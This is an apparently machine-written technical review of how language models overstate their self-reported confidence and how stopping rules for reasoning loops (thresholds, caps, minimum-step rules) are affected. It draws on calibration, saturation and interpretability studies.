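# Overstated self-reported confidence in language models, and rules that keep reasoning loops from stopping too early

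## Loops that stop when the model says it is sure

A reasoning loop calls a language model several times on one question, so that later calls can extend, criticise or revise the output of earlier ones. In many systems, after each pass the model outputs an estimate of how likely its latest answer is to be right, and the software stops the loop once that estimate is high enough. Language models tend to give high estimates whether or not the answer is right, so such a loop can stop on an error that another pass would have corrected. Two simple remedies are to cap the estimate the software uses and to require a minimum number of passes.

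The usual loop generates an answer, criticises it and revises it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), an early description of this loop, used one model for all three tasks, with no extra training. Each revision prompt included the earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model could avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ended at a preset step, or when the model's feedback contained a stopping indicator such as a score.

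An iteration is one pass of such a loop, and the controller is the part of the system that decides after each iteration whether to continue. The controller is often a few lines of ordinary code. According to the Google Agent Development Kit's *Loop agents*, the kit's looping component does not decide when to stop, so the builder must either set a maximum number of iterations or have an agent inside the loop signal that some condition holds.

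Let c_t be the confidence the model reports at iteration t, let τ be the confidence threshold, and let T be the largest number of iterations the builder will pay for. The rule is:

stop at the first iteration t where c_t is at least τ, or at the maximum T.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, write the threshold part in the same form, as the earliest step at which a score reaches a set value, and they treat a broad family of "stop-when-confident" methods as instances of it. (Their own scores come from the statistics of the model's output tokens, and they apply the rule inside a single chain of reasoning.)

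Confluent, a data-streaming company, lets customers turn on a version of this rule with a line of configuration. Its *Improve Agent Output with Reflection Workflows* describes a loop in which a drafter writes and a critic returns a verdict, a list of problems and a confidence between 0 and 1. In confidence mode, the loop ends when the critic's confidence reaches a threshold (0.8 by default) or when the loop reaches its iteration limit (ten by default). Each iteration takes at least two model calls.

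The documentation includes a sample exchange about an insurance claim, in which the input is "broken windshield" and a pair of map coordinates. The critic finds that the first draft lacks a cost estimate and reports a confidence of 0.4. The second draft adds a cost of 350, and the critic reports 0.95 and a verdict of "approved", which ends the loop. The default confidence threshold would have stopped it at the same point. But the second draft also describes a crack about six inches long on the passenger side, which nothing in the input supports. The exchange is an illustration, not a measured run. The same model writes and critiques the drafts, so the 0.95 is its rating of its own work.

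In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model can attach a confidence to its answer. The controller compares that number with τ before it calls the critic, so the critic never sees a sufficiently confident first answer. *AREX* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a research agent that searches the web, then submits an answer, its evidence and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The controller accepts the answer if the score is at least τ. Otherwise the agent either builds on what it found or starts again from the original question. If the rounds run out, the system returns the answer that the agent scored highest. Oracle's agent kit is a little stricter, since the agent must both call a submission tool and meet a minimum confidence, unless it reaches a token or iteration limit first.

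### Why anyone stops on confidence

A loop can instead run for a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, writes that loops with a writer and a critic almost always run to a preset maximum, which does too much work on easy questions and cuts off hard ones. His experiment supports the first criticism. On 60 questions that each required facts from several passages, three rounds scored the same as six and used 53% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A single round scored no worse than six and used 86% fewer tokens. A small language model did the scoring, so it could have missed small differences in quality.

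Madaan and colleagues report better evidence that a hard question can suffer from too few rounds, which those averages do not show. When the task was to speed up computer code, the average score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 with the first revision and had reached only 28.8 after the third. When the task was to write a sentence containing a long list of required concepts, the score was 40.3 after one revision and 49.7 after three. Stopping after one revision would have lowered the code score by less than two points and the sentence score by more than nine, so no single limit suits both tasks.

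A confidence threshold τ is meant to let the loop run for a different number of iterations on each question. Easy questions should reach τ early and leave more of the budget for hard ones, which is why, according to Wang and colleagues, adaptive stopping can match the accuracy of a fixed budget with fewer tokens in total. They caution that one must then choose τ instead of a budget, which can be harder because the scale of a confidence score often has no clear meaning.

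The rule is still ordinary engineering advice. In Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance for people who build agents, *AGENTCOST01-BP01 Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops* lists "using fixed iteration counts instead of confidence thresholds" as a bad practice, on the grounds that fixed counts waste tokens and cut complex reasoning short. AWS recommends giving every agent a maximum iteration count, a confidence threshold and a token budget.

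The guidance is less settled on whose confidence should count. Further down the same page, AWS tells builders to prefer thresholds based on measured quality, such as a separate judging model's grades, over the agent's self-reports. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTPERF02-BP01 Design efficient reasoning pipelines*, lists "the agent's own confidence assessment" as an acceptable reason to stop, along with a critic's signal that no revision is needed and automatic checks of the output. Someone who read only the companion page could reasonably conclude that a self-report is enough.

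### Four things called confidence

"Confidence" can refer to several different measurements, so a threshold of 0.9 means little unless the builder specifies which one it applies to.

Self-reported confidence is a number or phrase the model gives to say how likely its own claim is to be correct. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) prompts models for a number from 0 to 100, either immediately or after written reasoning, and rescales it to 0–1. Asking for confidence this way adds a few words to the output and works with any system that returns text.

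Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes, rather than from what the model says about its own confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the nth root for an answer of n tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model produces these probabilities whenever it generates text, whereas someone has to prompt it for a self-report. A controller that receives only the text cannot compute this measure.

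Measuring agreement between samples means asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and counting how many answers match. If 14 of 20 sampled answers match, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that sampling takes an order of magnitude more computation.

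The remaining kind of confidence score comes from a probe, a classifier that reads the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Researchers train the probe on questions where they know whether the model answered correctly, then use its prediction as the confidence score. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model seldom have. A probe can detect information that is missing from the model's self-report. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models whose stated confidence was near the maximum whether their answers were right or wrong, while probes on the same questions could still partly separate right answers from wrong ones.

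Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared self-reports, agreement and probes on five open models of up to 7 billion parameters, using factual and mathematical questions. The self-reports were almost unrelated to the other signals, with a rank correlation of 0.086 (1 means that two measures put the questions in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated). Agreement and the probes were moderately correlated, partly because the researchers had trained the probes to predict whether sampled answers would disagree.

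Loops mostly use the self-report anyway, seemingly because it is convenient. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that the software downstream of a model usually receives only the generated text.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

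Take a model that answers ten questions, says "95%" each time, and is right seven times.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. All ten answers fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

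The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. When a model reports the same confidence for seven right answers and three wrong ones, all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

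Now suppose the model reports 70% confidence each time and still gets seven right. Its ECE falls to zero, but its AUROC stays at 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always reporting its average accuracy, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Or suppose the model gives 95% confidence on the seven right answers and 90% on the three wrong ones. The AUROC is then 1.0, but the ECE is about as bad as before. It is 23.5 points if both values share a bin and 30.5 if they do not, so the measure depends heavily on the choice of bins. This model is badly calibrated but useful to a controller, because a threshold of 0.93 would accept all seven right answers and send the three wrong ones back for more work. No threshold can do that for a model that always gives the same confidence.

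In real measurements too, the signal with the lower expected calibration error (ECE) can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals, the self-reports had an ECE of about 0.04, compared with about 0.07 for agreement between samples. But agreement scored twice as high on a measure of how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. The self-reports had the lower ECE because, after an adjustment to calibrate them, they clustered near the models' average accuracy of 28%.

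Even when confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, many errors remain mixed in with the right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives typical AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions, across various methods. In its simulation at an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. A loop would rework those correct answers instead of withholding them, which takes more model calls and gives the model a chance to make them wrong.

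### The cap and the minimum-step rule

A cap (some builders call it clamping) is an upper limit that the controller applies to the reported confidence before comparing it with τ. With a cap of 0.85, reports of 0.95 and 0.99 both become 0.85, and a report of 0.60 does not change.

A minimum-step rule prevents the controller from stopping before iteration m, whatever the reported confidence. The loop then ends at the first iteration t ≥ m where the confidence c_t is at least the threshold τ, or at the limit T. A small example is the "warmup" setting in Shrivastava's code, which disables the test for stalled quality until a given round.

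## How reports pile up near the top of the scale

A cap or a minimum-step rule changes what a loop does only when the model would otherwise have reported enough confidence to stop, so how often these rules matter depends on the numbers models report. In most tests so far, models have repeatedly given the same few round numbers near the top of the scale. Some of the newest models are exceptions, at least on hard tasks.

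### A few values out of 101

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. Dai and Wang tested six models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; 1,319 school math problems from GSM8K; and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit popular misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

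Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95. Each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its reports, and the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values.

| Model | Most common report | Share of answers with that report | Accuracy on those answers | Accuracy on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% |
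| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% |

Each model's most common report was higher than the accuracy of the answers that received it, by 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Qwen3-30B. The last two columns matter more to a controller because they show how much that report should change its estimate of the model's accuracy. A report of 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro should raise the estimate by one point, from 78% to 79%. For the other five models, the most common report should raise it by 3 or 4 points.

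The exact figures need some caution because Dai and Wang put Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K at 75%, while *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model. If Dai and Wang's scoring marked some right answers wrong, the reports of 100 were less overconfident than they look.

The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini's reports, which seems inconsistent with its other numbers. Gemini reported 100 for about three in five of its wrong answers. No right answer can rank above those, so the AUROC could not have been much above 0.6.

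GPT-5.2's AUROC of 0.88 has no such problem, because its usual report was 95, which leaves room for higher ones. This is the study's best evidence that reports can be crowded together and still be informative. But the central 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned only about 12 points of the scale, so most of the useful differences were between numbers that a person would read as nearly the same.

### Changing the scale

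If a model's answer of 95 out of 100 were a considered estimate, the model should give an equivalent answer on a different scale, such as 19 on a scale from 0 to 20. Dai and Wang tested this by changing the scale and keeping the questions the same.

They compared the scales using metacognitive efficiency, a ratio borrowed from psychology. It divides how well the confidence reports separate right answers from wrong ones by how well they could, given the model's performance on the task. A value of 1 means the reports separate right from wrong answers as well as that performance allows.

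Every model did better on the scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one. Average efficiency rose from 0.76 to 0.82, though GPT-5.2 gained only 0.03. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than either, presumably because it is too coarse.

The improvement is odd because the shorter scale offered almost nothing new. It has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, and GPT-5.2 had already been choosing multiples of five 94% of the time. Yet on the MMLU questions, its reports on the shorter scale were about as varied as if it had used seven values equally often, compared with three on the usual scale.

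Another test kept 100 as the top and raised the bottom, so that 60 meant no confidence at all. Middling confidence should then have been about 80. Instead the reports crowded closer to 100. The central 90% of GPT-5.2's reports had covered about 12 points and now covered about 3, and its efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. All six models got substantially worse. (Raising the bottom to 20 made no significant difference.)

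Other scales had unusual ranges, such as 0 to 73. Only about a fifth of the integers in that range are multiples of five, but they made up 77% of GPT-5.2's reports and 82% of Gemini's. On a scale from 3 to 38, 18% of Gemini's reports were clearly outside the range.

So the number behaves largely like a default that the models only partly adjust to the scale they are given. Dai and Wang suspect that this default comes from the frequency of round numbers in training text. The number can't be purely a default, because a model that gave the same number for every question would have an AUROC of 0.5. Any information in the reports comes from the questions on which the models depart from the default.

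These results all come from prompts that asked for a confidence rating without reasoning about it. The main tests also always used the model's most likely output. When Dai and Wang added randomness for two of the models, the preference for round numbers weakened slightly and the advantage of the shorter scale stayed the same.

### Saturation and miscalibration

Saturation, the piling up of reports on one or a few high values, is a different fault from miscalibration, though the two are easy to confuse. A builder can repair only miscalibration after the reports are made.

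Suppose a badly calibrated model reports a confidence of 95 on answers that are right 80% of the time, and 85 on answers that are right 50% of the time. A builder who has measured this can replace every 95 with 80 and every 85 with 50. The controller then has accurate numbers that still differ between the two groups.

The same repair helps little with the model in the earlier example that reported 95% confidence on all ten questions. It corrects the average, but the controller still can't identify which answers need more work. All ten reports still share one value, so a threshold at or below that value stops every loop at the first opportunity, and a higher one stops none.

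Cacioli (2026) argues in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* that saturated reports like these are an invalid measurement rather than a badly calibrated one. He writes that "no post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted."

His evidence is a study of seven small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He registered his hypotheses and cut-offs before collecting the data. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and gave its confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of a model's reports were 95% or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Across more than 500 questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it never reported confidence below 50%. The models' accuracy was between 59% and 76%.

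Cacioli then applied a screen adapted from personality testing, where psychologists check that someone answered a questionnaire meaningfully before interpreting the score. All seven models failed. A model fails if more than 95% of its confidence reports fall on one side of 50, or if at least about 95% of its wrong answers come with high confidence, defined as a report of 50 or more.

He also tried replacing the percentage with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but this was worse. Accuracy on the trivia itself fell below 5% in five of the seven models, apparently because the new prompt disrupted how they answered.

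The distinction is sound, but the screen can't settle every case. It would reject even the earlier example of a model that gave 95% to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones, because every report is above 50%. GPT-5.2's reports may be a milder case of this.

Cacioli's models had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, so they were not hidden successes of that kind. He explains that these figures depend on the 3% to 13% of reports below the ceiling, which leaves a controller with nothing to act on for the other questions.

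He is cautious about generalizing, because he tested only small models with one plain numerical prompt on one kind of question. He notes that other researchers found graded reports in a model with 27 billion parameters. In his own data, the average confidence of all seven models on each question still correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty.

Saturated reports can be well calibrated if the model is nearly always right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models answered 102 questions by reading values off pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported almost the same average, 97.8, but got 84.3% right. With averages that high, both models' reports must have been close to the top of the scale, but only Gemini's were well above its accuracy.

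### Reports below the ceiling

Reports sometimes pile up just below the top of the scale. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven models from different companies to rate 1,946 earnings-call transcripts for qualities such as optimism and clarity, and to give a confidence between 0 and 1 for each rating. About 30% of the confidences were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95.

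This clustering could cause problems for a builder even if no report reaches 1.0. Confluent's default threshold is also 0.8, so with reports like these, nearly a third would pass if the code tests for "at least 0.8" and fail if it tests for "more than 0.8".

High-confidence ratings were also not more dependable. The average rank correlation between two models' ratings was 0.52. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the transcripts on which both models were at or above their own usual confidence, the correlation fell to 0.48, and stricter cut-offs lowered it further. These correlations measure agreement, not accuracy, because an earnings call has no correct optimism score. The models were also cheap and mostly old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Their confidence reports might have clustered around 0.80 because of the task, the models or the scale, and the study can't separate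 these explanations.

Calibration varies among better models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an expected calibration error of about 0.07 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It found 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Dai and Wang had found 0.15 for the same model. Calibration evidently depends on the questions and the prompt as well as the model.

Results on newer models from the second half of 2026 are scattered across studies of other subjects. One of the clearest comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), which asked models to name the person who wrote a text. This is very hard, and the models' confidence fell accordingly. The table compares some of those results with Sánchez's chart quiz.

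| Task | Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9 | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 84.3% |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3 | 97.1% |
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5 | 27.0% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9 | 10.9% |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0 | 16.7% |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43 | 5% |

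A model that always reported confidence near 95 could not have produced the bottom half of this table. The Claude models reported less confidence than their accuracy justified. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more on a quarter of its answers, and 86.6% of those named the right person. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

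This task may make the models' confidence reports look more accurate than they usually are, though. Identifying who wrote an anonymous text is obviously difficult, so low confidence is a safe guess. A reasoning loop is more likely to stop too early on a hard question that looks easy.

Reports can also cluster in the middle of the scale and say little about accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of whether models can tell a writer's age, Claude Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 67.7, with a standard deviation of 7 points and a correlation of only 0.12 with correctness. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62.4 with essentially no correlation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.3 and was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Stated confidence was a much better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct.

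The most encouraging recent figures come from agents that worked on a task before reporting their confidence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, gave twelve agents decades of raw satellite data and asked how the land had changed. The agents wrote code and looked at images before submitting an answer with a confidence. Among the eight most accurate, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.85 for GPT-6.1 Terra, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.79. Those reports would be some use to a controller, but AUROC does not show where on the scale they lie, so it doesn't help in setting τ.

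### Confidence in intermediate claims

Nearly everything above concerns final answers. A reasoning loop often has to act on an intermediate claim, such as a single step in an argument or an answer it may still revise, and there is much less evidence about those. The two closest studies did not check whether the intermediate claims were true.

Han and colleagues tested FineCE, a method for estimating confidence partway through an answer. They took the beginning of an answer, had the model finish it 30 times and counted how many of the endings were correct. If 21 were correct, they gave the partial answer a confidence of 0.7. They then trained the model to predict this number from the partial text.

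For comparison, the researchers also asked models to break each problem into steps and state a confidence for every step. On five of the six benchmarks, these self-reports had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. The trained estimates reached 0.71 to 0.78 on the same benchmarks, so partial answers contain information that is not reflected in the stated confidences.

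Stepwise reports also did worse than reports on finished answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.62 for the steps and 0.73 for the final answer. The two newer models had a lower AUROC for steps on all five benchmarks, while the oldest of the three, Llama 2 13B, showed no consistent difference.

On the sixth benchmark, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems called AIME24, the stepwise reports scored between 0.20 and 0.30. Scores that low would mean that the models were more confident when they were heading for a wrong answer, but the evidence is weak because the models solved only one to four of the problems (3% to 13%).

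A more basic problem with the comparison is that the prompt asked how likely each step was to be correct, but Han and colleagues scored the reply against whether the final answer was correct. A model that took a sound first step, said so, and then made a mistake in the third that led to a wrong answer would be penalized for its accurate report on the first. The low scores therefore show that stepwise reports are poor predictors of the outcome, but leave open whether they are accurate about the steps themselves. AUROC also can't reveal saturation, so it remains unclear whether these reports piled up on a few values.

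The other study, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026), gives an indirect view of the pile-up. It describes Chain-of-Self-Questioning, which makes a model examine what it knows before it answers. The model lists the pieces of information the question requires and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. If the average is at least the threshold τ, the model answers using the pieces it has accepted. Otherwise, it declines.

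Şenol ran this on TruthfulQA with eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, and varied the threshold:

| Threshold τ | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.60 | 94.4% | 88.6% |
| 0.70 | 94.3% | 88.6% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 89.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced the share of questions the models answered by less than one percentage point. Hardly any of the average confidences fell in that range, and Şenol attributes this small change to how concentrated the scores were. Since 87.6% of the averages were at least 0.90, most of the individual confidences must have been high too.

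On TruthfulQA, answers above the 0.90 threshold were right about 90% of the time, so the reported confidence was not badly miscalibrated. The gate was also somewhat selective. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models answered 31% of the questions it held back incorrectly, compared with 13% of all questions.

However, eight of the eleven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, had accuracies between 89.0% and 89.2% on the benchmark when they answered directly. Models so different should not score so similarly, so something other than their knowledge was probably limiting the scores.

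A smaller test on harder questions raises more concern about using reported confidence to stop a loop. Şenol gave five of the models 300 short factual questions, which they answered correctly about 59% of the time with step-by-step prompting. Their average confidence in the required information was at least 0.90 on 83% of the questions, and a third of their answers to those questions were wrong. Şenol did not check each piece of information, so some of those errors may have come from combining correct facts badly.

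## Why a model rates its own claims so highly

Researchers have proposed several causes for models' high self-reported confidence. A model may rate an answer more highly because the answer is presented as its own. The number may reflect the model's readiness to submit the answer more than the chance that it is right. Part of the network may raise the number, and training may reward confidence or fail to penalize it. All of these can be true at once, but they don't all suggest the same remedy.

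### Answers in the model's own turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the "assistant's", meaning the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these markers to test whether presenting an answer as the model's own changes its confidence in that answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's turn with the question.

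One study tested six open models on MMLU and measured confidence in three ways: as a percentage, as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. Every model was more confident in the assistant version on every measure. The average gap was 18 points for percentages, 27 for phrases and 16 for the probability of "true". GPT-5.2, tested separately, had gaps of 11, 22 and 8 points.

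The effect varied widely in size. The table shows how many percentage points more confidence each open model reported when the answer was in its own turn.

| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU, no options listed | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5 | 2.9 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.4 | 25.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
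| Gemma 3 27B | 32.1 | 16.1 | 1.6 |

Chat models also tend to agree with their users. If that tendency had dominated, the models would have rated the user's answers higher than their own.

On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked about all four options in turn, so the model had not chosen most of the answers presented as its own. The experiment therefore tests the effect of labelling an answer as the model's, rather than the effect of the model having produced it. Only one option can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn.

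Ownership explains only part of the overconfidence, since the models were far too confident even about the user's answers. In the ordinary chat format, the percentage reports had an average ECE of about 0.61 across the six models. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the error by 0.18, a little under a third.

The wording of the two prompts also differed, with the assistant version asking about "your answer" and the user version about "the answer", so part of the gap may come from the word "your". The study includes no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A plot of individual answers offers some hope that it does, because it shows a cluster of wrong answers that received confidence near zero in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's.

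The confidence a critic reports in a reflection loop may therefore depend on whether the software presents the draft as the model's own turn or as material from someone else. An 18-point shift is enough to move many reported scores across a threshold.

### Readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether self-reports measure the chance of being right at all. In the first stage, a model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would follow. In the second stage, the model saw its answer again and had to commit to it or abstain. A fictitious user would receive the answer if the model committed and "I don't know" if it abstained.

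Kumaran could therefore measure how well the confidence reports separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well they separated answers the model later committed to from those it withheld. He first tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which they answered without written reasoning.

Confidence reported on a labelled ten-step scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. Calibrated token-probability confidence reached 0.62 to 0.80. Reported confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token-probability confidence predicted both about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02.

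The same pattern appeared in four models that reason in writing before they answer. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, self-reports predicted commitment better than correctness, by a median of 0.16. Token probabilities lost their advantage in predicting correctness, and self-reports did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. A reasoning model's answer is usually fixed by the time it writes the answer token, so the probability of that token reflects little of the earlier uncertainty.

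These results could also arise if the model's confidence report is just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model commits whenever that estimate is high enough. The report would then predict commitment almost perfectly and correctness only roughly, even though it contained only evidence about correctness.

Kumaran checked this by statistically removing the part of each report that token-probability confidence could account for. The remainder of the labelled reports still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at chance level (median 0.49). So the reports contain something related to commitment that isn't evidence about the answer. This argument holds only if token probabilities are a good stand-in for the model's evidence, which is a reasonable assumption for the first four models but much less so for the reasoning models.

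He also trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden states from immediately after the answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining. A probe predicting whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one predicting whether the answer was correct reached 0.66.

In an earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed that confidence inside a model affects its decisions as well as predicting them. They took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added it to the model's hidden states on new questions, a technique called activation steering. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the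 first setting and only slightly lower, 53.7%, at the second. The extra answers were therefore not much worse than the rest, which means the model's abstentions had been screening out few errors.

The researchers had sorted those questions by token-probability confidence, so the steering result does not directly concern self-reports. Self-reports were worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers, but in all four models they helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. In a later study, Kumaran intervened on self-reported confidence in Gemma 4 by steering along the part of the self-report pattern that token-probability confidence did not share. Pushing it towards low confidence made the model abstain more.

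This kind of signal works poorly in a stopping rule. If the reported confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to submit the answer, comparing it with τ is close to asking the model whether it is ready to stop. The most important wrong answers to catch are the ones the model would readily submit, and those tend to get high reported confidence.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and would withhold 10% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. (The 15-point difference is within the 3-to-22-point range Kumaran measured in the first four models.) If the model's reported confidence followed its commitment exactly, a threshold between the answers it would give and those it would withhold would accept 54 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The loop would stop at once on three-quarters of the model's errors, and 36% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 40% if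 it accepted everything.

However, the models in these experiments could only submit an answer or abstain; they could not run another iteration. A model might submit a doubtful answer when the alternative is "I don't know", but keep working if it could.

A builder could also put the threshold in the prompt and let the model apply it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tried this by telling models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage confident. GPT-4o was cautious. According to their fitted model of its behavior, it abstained half the time when its token-probability confidence was 80% and the instructed threshold was only about 46%. Gemma 3 27B, given the same prompt, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Many rewordings of the prompt made Gemma abstain much more often, so the effective threshold depended on the phrasing as well as the number.

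### Inside the network

Two studies have looked for the computation that produces a model's confidence rating. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when it happens. The model might evaluate its answer only when a prompt asks for a rating, or it might form an evaluation as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. A language model's hidden states at one token can't depend on later tokens, so if the state just after the answer already influences the rating, the evaluation must have existed before the request.

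They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and concentrated on the line break that follows the answer:

- Steering the hidden states at the line break moved the rating up or down. Steering them at the next token had no effect.
- The researchers took the hidden state at the line break from a question with a low rating and put it into a question with a high one. The rating fell, although the second question and its answer had not changed.
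- They prevented the token that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%.

The last result came from a short prompt. With a longer prompt, cutting off the line break had no more effect than the control, perhaps because the information reached the rating through the words in between. The other interventions at the line break had only partial effects, and the researchers call retrieval the dominant route rather than the only one.

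The stored evaluation was more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

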